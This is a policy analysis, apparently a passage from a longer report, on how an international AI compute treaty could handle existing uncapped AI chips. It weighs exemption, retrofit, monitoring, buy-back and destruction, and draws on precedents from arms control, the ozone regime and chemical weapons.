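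Public records reveal much less about small sales. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, or roughly 450 chips at $30,000 each. C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an undercount. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips.

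Governments have recovered few of the chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 1,700 chips even if none of it was cash. Fortune (2026) reported nearly $420 million in US penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, but $252 million of that was a penalty on Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment.

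A treaty could be better than export controls at finding hidden chips, because inspectors would have serial numbers and a right to visit, and China, if it joined, would have to help. Chinese law does not currently forbid the resale of smuggled chips. But journalists found many of the sellers because sellers need to attract customers. A state that kept chips for its own secret project would not advertise them, so investigators might detect less than the quarter that Epoch AI assumes.

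### Whether inspectors could stop searching

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty tracks every new chip, inspectors need to detect hidden capacity only when the agreement begins, because no more chips can escape tracking afterwards. They consider such tracking feasible. One company, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced chip production, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors, so a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not practical today.

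The hidden stock could not grow if manufacturers capped all new chips, inspectors tracked them, and declared legacy chips stayed under control. But the search would have to continue for as long as the chips missed at the start could still do harm. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, 100,000 hidden H100s would take about 13 years to fall below the 29,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. As training methods improved, a hidden cluster that was too small at first could also become large enough.

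Losing track of even a small share of new chips would matter. If world capacity grew 2.5-fold in a year from the 31 million H100e of mid-2026, manufacturers would add about 46 million. If inspectors lost track of 0.1 per cent of that, they would miss 46,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 3 per cent of the world's stock into China by the end of 2025. If inspectors lost track of the same share of the new capacity, they would miss 1.4 million H100e.

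Such leaks would be less dangerous once manufacturers had switched to capped chips. Until then, every new chip that went missing would add to the hidden legacy stock, and a state with its own chip factories could add to it for longer by staying outside the treaty.

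## Choosing between exemption, conversion and destruction

A treaty has to set rules for what owners may do with the legacy chips they declare. A lenient rule leaves a large stock of unrestricted computing capacity, but a harsh one gives owners a reason not to declare their chips, and inspectors have few good ways to find undeclared chips.

### Six possible rules

| Rule | Main cost | What it leaves open | Who loses most |
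|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Almost nothing | The whole legacy stock | States and firms with few old chips |
| Use until a fixed end date | Whatever the chips are still worth on that date | Forbidden runs until then | Owners who cannot buy replacements |
| Use only after a retrofit | Engineering work, and slower traffic between pods | Removal of the limit, especially by a state | Companies that train large models, and owners whose chips cannot take the retrofit |
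| Use only in monitored sites | Inspectors, relocation and some loss of secrecy | A state can expel the inspectors and keep the chips | Small owners and military users |
| Buy-back | Perhaps $500 billion for the whole stock | Chips whose owners refuse to sell | Taxpayers |
| Destruction without payment | The full remaining value of the chips | Undeclared chips | Recent buyers |

A treaty can combine these rules, for example by requiring a retrofit at once and setting an end date several years later. Where monitoring cannot give enough assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a stricter version of the monitored site, in which operators switch the hardware off and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. The owner would keep the chips but earn nothing from them while they lost value.

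In a simple model, paying owners to give up their chips lowers the fine needed to deter them from hiding them. Let V be the chip's value to the owner, P the payment for giving it up, q the probability that inspectors find it if it is hidden, and F the fine if they do. If inspectors also confiscate any hidden chip they find, hiding it is worth (1 − q)V − qF on average. The owner therefore does better by hiding the chip than by giving it up unless F is at least ((1 − q)V − P) / q.

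Suppose inspectors find a quarter of hidden chips, the share of diversion that Epoch AI assumes investigators detect. If the treaty destroyed chips without payment, the fine would have to be three times a chip's value to deter owners from hiding chips. If owners received half the value, a fine equal to the value would be enough, and if they received three-quarters, no fine would be necessary. Buying chips can therefore cost less than it seems, because it reduces spending on searches. This calculation fits commercial firms but not a state that wants a military capability, since the chips may be worth far more to that state than any market price.

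### The value at stake

Between February 2022 and October 2025, Nvidia earned $263.5 billion from AI computing products, nearly all of it from hardware, according to company accounts compiled by Epoch AI. The chips have lost part of that value since. The table spreads each period's revenue evenly over a life of three or six years, the ends of the range that Epoch AI considers likely. It excludes sales after October 2025.

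| Assumed life | Value left in October 2025 | In October 2026 | In October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $167 billion | $86 billion | Nothing |
| Six years | $215 billion | $171 billion | $83 billion |

An end date three years away would thus cost owners much less than immediate destruction. The estimates are probably too low while computing is scarce, since rental prices for these chips rose in 2026 instead of falling.

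For a buy-back, replacement cost is a better guide, because most owners would want to keep computing. Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100e. If capped chips cost the same per H100e, replacing the roughly 31 million H100e of mid-2026 would cost more than $500 billion, about half of what the world invests in AI each year. A smaller programme could start with the A100s and A800s. Replacing them would cost about $5.5 billion and remove enough capacity for 11 runs of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

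However, basing payments on H100e would be unfair to owners of H20s. Nvidia sold H20s for about $12,000 each, so the 1.5 million in existence cost their buyers about $18 billion. At $17,000 per H100e, those buyers would receive less than $4 billion. They paid that much because the H20's large memory makes it useful for running models, despite its slow arithmetic. Payments based on market prices would avoid this problem, but buying H20s would then be an expensive way to remove training capacity, so it would make more sense to restrict their links and let owners keep them.

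In the United States, the choice of rule also affects whether the government must compensate chip owners. Scher and colleagues expect that it might use its power to take private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. Courts are less willing to order compensation when a law only restricts how owners use their property, so a retrofit or monitoring rule would probably cost the government less. The amendment could also stop the government from refusing compensation for chips that companies bought after negotiations became likely, because those purchases were legal.

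### States that cannot buy replacements

An end date hurts a country that cannot buy new chips far more than one that can. Suppose two states begin with equal stocks of legacy chips. One buys enough capped chips to expand its total capacity 2.5-fold a year, while export controls prevent the other from buying any. If both have to destroy their legacy chips after two years, the first loses 16 per cent of its capacity and the second loses all of it.

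China is somewhere between these cases. It has Huawei's chips and some smuggled Nvidia ones, but US rules have cut off its legal supply of several Nvidia models, including, from April 2025, the H20. Epoch AI expected sales of the H200, a 2024 model, to begin there in 2026. Chinese negotiators could reasonably say that applying the same end-date rule to everyone would take more from China than from the United States.

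Permanent exemption has the opposite problem. It would preserve an American advantage over China of about seven to one in unrestricted chips.

An exchange would be fairer than either. A party could hand in legacy chips and receive capped ones of equal capacity. Replacing China's legally imported and smuggled chips this way would cost about $30 billion, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. If the exchange came with an amnesty, Chinese owners would have a reason to declare smuggled chips, but the amnesty would reward people who broke US law. The larger obstacle is that the US government would have to let China buy capped advanced chips. Scher and colleagues already count the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their agreement.

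### Exemptions for magazines and refrigerants

The United States tried a permanent exemption in 1994, when Congress banned the manufacture and sale of ammunition magazines holding more than ten rounds. The ban did not apply to magazines made before it took effect on 13 September. People could keep them, sell them and import more.

In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), the criminologist Christopher Koper estimated that Americans owned about 25 million guns with large magazines in 1994. By 2000, importers had brought in at least 4.8 million large magazines made before the ban, and they had permission to import about 47 million. Criminals' use of guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s in the four cities Koper studied, and he thought the huge exempt stock was the likely reason. The ban expired in 2004, before the stock had run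 down.

The law also made new magazines hard to tell from old ones. Manufacturers had to put serial numbers on new magazines made for the police and the army, but courts had to presume that a magazine without a serial number was exempt. A chip treaty should reverse that presumption by treating any data-centre chip missing from the register as a violation until its owner explains it.

In other ways, chips are easier to regulate than gun magazines. Magazines are cheap, work as well after twenty years as when new, and were owned by millions of people. By contrast, five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and a chip loses much of its commercial value within a few years. But if the treaty sets a fixed limit on training, a chip's danger doesn't fall with its commercial value, because an H100 will contribute as many operations to a forbidden run in 2030 as it does today.

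The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also exempted existing stock, and did much better. It required countries to phase out production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, but let owners keep using refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam that already contained them. Owners could also convert some older equipment, such as car air conditioners, to use other gases. Developed countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, developing countries were due to stop by 2010, and the ozone layer is recovering.

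Megan Lickley, Susan Solomon and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* (2020) that continuing leaks from the old equipment could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. The leaks would also have the same warming effect as nine billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Legal old stock also helped hide illegal new production. In the 1990s, smugglers passed off newly made CFCs as recycled gas, which traders could still import. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012. They had to consider whether old foam and demolished buildings were responsible before concluding that someone was probably making the gas again. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.

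Chip inspectors should find such fraud easier to detect because chips, unlike gases, have serial numbers. CFCs leak whether or not anyone intends it, and a six-year delay in the ozone layer's recovery is tolerable. Legacy chips, by contrast, do no harm until someone connects them for a forbidden run, but a small fraction of the stock may be enough for that. A treaty could therefore fail even if it removed 95 per cent of legacy chips, whereas removing 95 per cent of CFCs would prevent most of the damage they cause.

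### Existing stocks in the fissile material talks

Diplomats have argued since the 1990s about a treaty to end the production of fissile materials, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. As Podvig (2024), in *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*, explains, a major disagreement is over what to do with material that already exists. A treaty could:

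- leave existing stocks out;
- cover only what each state calls excess to its military needs;
- provide a way to eliminate material released by separate disarmament agreements;
- require states to declare their stocks, and perhaps to reduce or eliminate them.

Negotiations on a fissile material cutoff treaty (FMCT) have not begun after more than three decades. Pakistan has been the most persistent opponent of leaving existing stocks out of the treaty. In 2014 its ambassador, Zamir Akram, objected to a treaty that would end future production "without addressing existing stockpiles", according to *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. He objected because of the imbalance with India. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (Podvig, Shea and Fedchenko, 2017) gives estimates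 of 5.7 tonnes of plutonium outside international safeguards for India and 0.2 tonnes for Pakistan, with almost equal amounts of highly enriched uranium. Podvig notes that India is unlikely to use plutonium of the disputed grade directly in weapons. Pakistan still saw it as a reason to block the talks, and China could make a similar argument about American chips.

The voluntary approach has had mixed results. Russia turned about 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel, and the United States eliminated or converted about 163 tonnes of its own. The two countries also agreed in 2010 to eliminate 34 tonnes of plutonium each, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). The United States ended its own disposal programme in May 2025 and offered the surplus plutonium to industry.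 France has said it will use material from weapons it retired in the 1990s to make new ones if necessary.

The two countries would have to enrich the converted uranium again to make it usable in weapons, but the plutonium they merely set aside is still available. Chips that are in storage or have had their cables unplugged could likewise be put back into use, so if the parties want a reduction to be permanent, they have to destroy the chips.

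Plutonium from the 1960s is still usable in weapons, so states can argue about it for 30 years without the problem changing much. But legacy chips wear out, and they could become a small part of world capacity within a few years as capped chips are added. Delaying a chip treaty is still dangerous, because manufacturers keep adding legacy chips until the parties agree.

### Declaration and destruction of chemical weapons

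The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best example of a treaty that required members to destroy their entire stock. The United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles in July 2023. By then the OPCW (2023), which enforces the treaty, had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons.

The convention's rules, set out in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, required states to declare the exact location and contents of every storage site. States could then move weapons out only to destroy them. They had to destroy at least 1 per cent of the most dangerous category within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of it within ten. The parties could extend the last deadline by up to five years.

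The two largest holders of chemical weapons missed even the extended 2012 deadline for destroying them. Russia, with about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017. The United States, which had declared nearly 30,000 tonnes according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, finished in 2023. The other parties let both countries continue under supervision, and the treaty remained in force.

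Chips would need a much faster destruction schedule than chemical weapons. If a treaty required owners to destroy only 20 per cent within five years, 16 million of 20 million H100e could remain, enough for about 550 runs of 10²⁶ operations. By the ten-year deadline, most owners would have retired their chips for commercial reasons. A faster schedule is technically easy because a recycling company can shred a circuit board in seconds, whereas states had to build special plants to destroy nerve agents safely.

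The percentages also had a political purpose. The annex bases the order of destruction on "levelling out", which means that holders of large stocks reduce them towards the level of smaller ones. Once the United States and Russia had each destroyed 45 per cent, the gap between their stocks would have shrunk from about 10,000 tonnes to 5,500. If the United States and China each destroyed 45 per cent of their legacy chips, the American lead would fall from about 12 million H100e to 7 million, based on late-2025 stocks. China might still object, because the ratio between the two stocks would stay at seven to one until destruction was complete.

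Chemical weapons and legacy chips differ most in their civilian value. Few governments wanted to keep ageing nerve agents, which were costly to guard and had no peaceful use. Legacy chips are used to answer customers' questions and help with medical research, and they earn their owners billions of dollars. The Chemical Weapons Convention's treatment of factories is a closer comparison. Members declared 97 sites that had produced chemical weapons, and they agreed to let 23 be converted to peaceful work under inspection instead of demolished. A chip in a well-isolated pod would have a similar status to a converted factory.

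Even this success covered only what states declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

Destroying declared chips would also prevent a state from breaking out of the treaty only if it left each state with very few unrestricted chips. A state with more than about 8,000 H100e of unrestricted capacity could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than a year. The United States has more than 14 million H100e, so it would have to destroy over 99.9 per cent of that capacity. No government is likely to accept that before it has replacements, so conversion and monitoring have to cover most of the stock at first.

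### Disposing of a chip

Whatever rule the parties choose for working chips, they need a procedure for broken and unwanted ones. Under Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues, such chips "continue to be treated as functional" until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and each destruction must produce a certificate. The draft leaves the approved methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

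Technicians can often repair a chip that no longer works in a server. If owners of 20 million chips reported 9 per cent of them, or 1.8 million, broken each year, an evader who could repair 2 per cent of those would have 36,000 working chips. If they were H100s, that would be more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

Aarne and Petrie have a similar idea for failed flexHEG devices, which owners would send to a trusted facility for destruction. The registry in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would likewise follow each chip from the factory to its destruction. Combining these proposals with the practice for chemical weapons gives a procedure in five steps:

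1. **Storage:** the owner removes the chip from its server and puts it in a sealed room or container. From then on, it may leave only for destruction or an approved repair.
2. **Identity check:** inspectors compare the serial number with the register. If the chip still works, they also ask it to sign a random number with its private key.
3. **Destruction:** the owner crushes or shreds the whole package, including the processor and its memory, while inspectors watch.
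4. **Certification:** the owner and inspectors sign a record of the serial numbers, date, place and method.
5. **Removal from the register:** the technical body moves the chip to a permanent list of destroyed chips. If the same serial number turns up later, inspectors will know that something is wrong.

The identity check is the weakest step. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined adversary, and a chip that no longer works cannot produce a cryptographic signature. An owner could keep the real chip and have inspectors watch the destruction of a worthless board with a copied label. Inspectors could open a random sample to check for the right processor. If 29,000 of the 1.8 million chips were fakes, opening about 185 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

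Chips could be destroyed at a central facility or on site. A central facility can have better equipment and permanent staff, but chips could be stolen during any shipment to it. A site with 100,000 chips might retire 9,000 a year, so inspectors could bring a shredder there every month or two. Small owners could send their chips to the central facility in sealed containers, and staff would check the number and weight on arrival.

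### Memory and other parts

The draft treaty also forbids owners to salvage or resell components from retired chips unless the technical body allows it. The most valuable component is the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that this memory costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the 80 gigabytes in an H100 would cost $800 to $1,600 new, or 3 to 6 per cent of the price of a $25,000 chip. The memory would also be difficult to remove intact, because manufacturers bond it and the processor into one package. Most owners would therefore lose little by shredding it.

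A state that makes its own processors but cannot buy enough new memory might try to recover memory from old chips and put it in new, uncapped ones. The parties should therefore require owners to destroy the memory together with the processor, as the draft treaty would by default.

Most of the rest of the server poses less risk. Owners can unplug ordinary memory modules, storage drives, power supplies and cooling equipment and use them in other computers. The technical body could put these parts on a standing list of authorised items, so that owners would not have to ask each time. The list should exclude fast network adapters, switches and cables, because an evader could use them to connect isolated pods. The parties could send this networking equipment to capped clusters that need it or destroy it with the chips.

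### A uniform rule or a graded one

A single rule for every legacy chip would be simple and look fair, but Podvig, Shea and Fedchenko describe how hard it is to apply one standard to states with very unequal nuclear stocks. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. Russia had about 180 tonnes outside safeguards, 22,500 times as much, so diverting 8 kilograms would barely change its military strength. Podvig and colleagues therefore doubt that the 8-kilogram standard suits countries that already have nuclear weapons.

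The case for a uniform standard is stronger for chips. A stock of 29,000 H100e is 0.2 per cent of American capacity and about 2.6 per cent of what China obtained openly, but either country could use it for the same forbidden run, so inspectors should look equally hard for a loss of that size in both countries.

A separate, graded rule would be better for what owners may do with declared chips. Drafters could grade by chip speed, cluster size, or both.

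Basing exemptions on chip speed is more appealing because it would spare older hardware and the countries that depend on it, but enough slow chips can do the same work as fast ones. Exempting every A100 and A800 would be tolerable under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, since an evader would need nearly all of them to complete a run of that size in 100 days, but not under a limit of 10²⁶. Exempting H20s too would increase the exempt capacity by about two-thirds.

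Cluster size is a better guide to what an owner could do immediately, though owners can split or combine clusters. Aarne and Petrie would let the parties raise the permitted size if oversight worked well, as well as lower it if oversight failed. A workable scheme could combine cluster size with whether the chips can take a retrofit:

| Declared chips | Rule |
|---|---|
| Broken or surplus chips | Sealed storage, then witnessed destruction |
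| Sets of up to 16 H100e | Normal use, with every data-centre chip on the register |
| Larger clusters that can take a retrofit | Retrofit and inspection, then an end date |
| Larger clusters that cannot | Monitored sites until the owner can exchange the chips for capped ones |

This scheme would keep most of the stock's civilian value, since isolated pods can still run models for customers. Companies that train large models would lose the most, but restricting them is the purpose of the treaty. Small owners would have to do little beyond registering. The exemption for small sets would be too generous under a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, so a treaty that strict would need to lower the exemption threshold or require a retrofit for small sets too.

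A commercial firm would probably comply, because it could keep earning money from its chips and would receive capped ones when it handed in the old ones. A state could still expel the inspectors and reconnect its clusters. That risk would shrink as the state exchanged its legacy chips and the parties destroyed them, so the pace of the exchange matters more for states than for firms.

The end date should depend on that exchange. If the treaty set the date at five years after the first sale of capped chips, a party that could not buy any would lose its computing capacity while its rivals kept theirs. Drafters could instead let each party keep its monitored legacy chips until other parties had offered it capped chips of equal capacity at the market price. A country that blocked those sales would then prolong its rival's right to keep the old chips.
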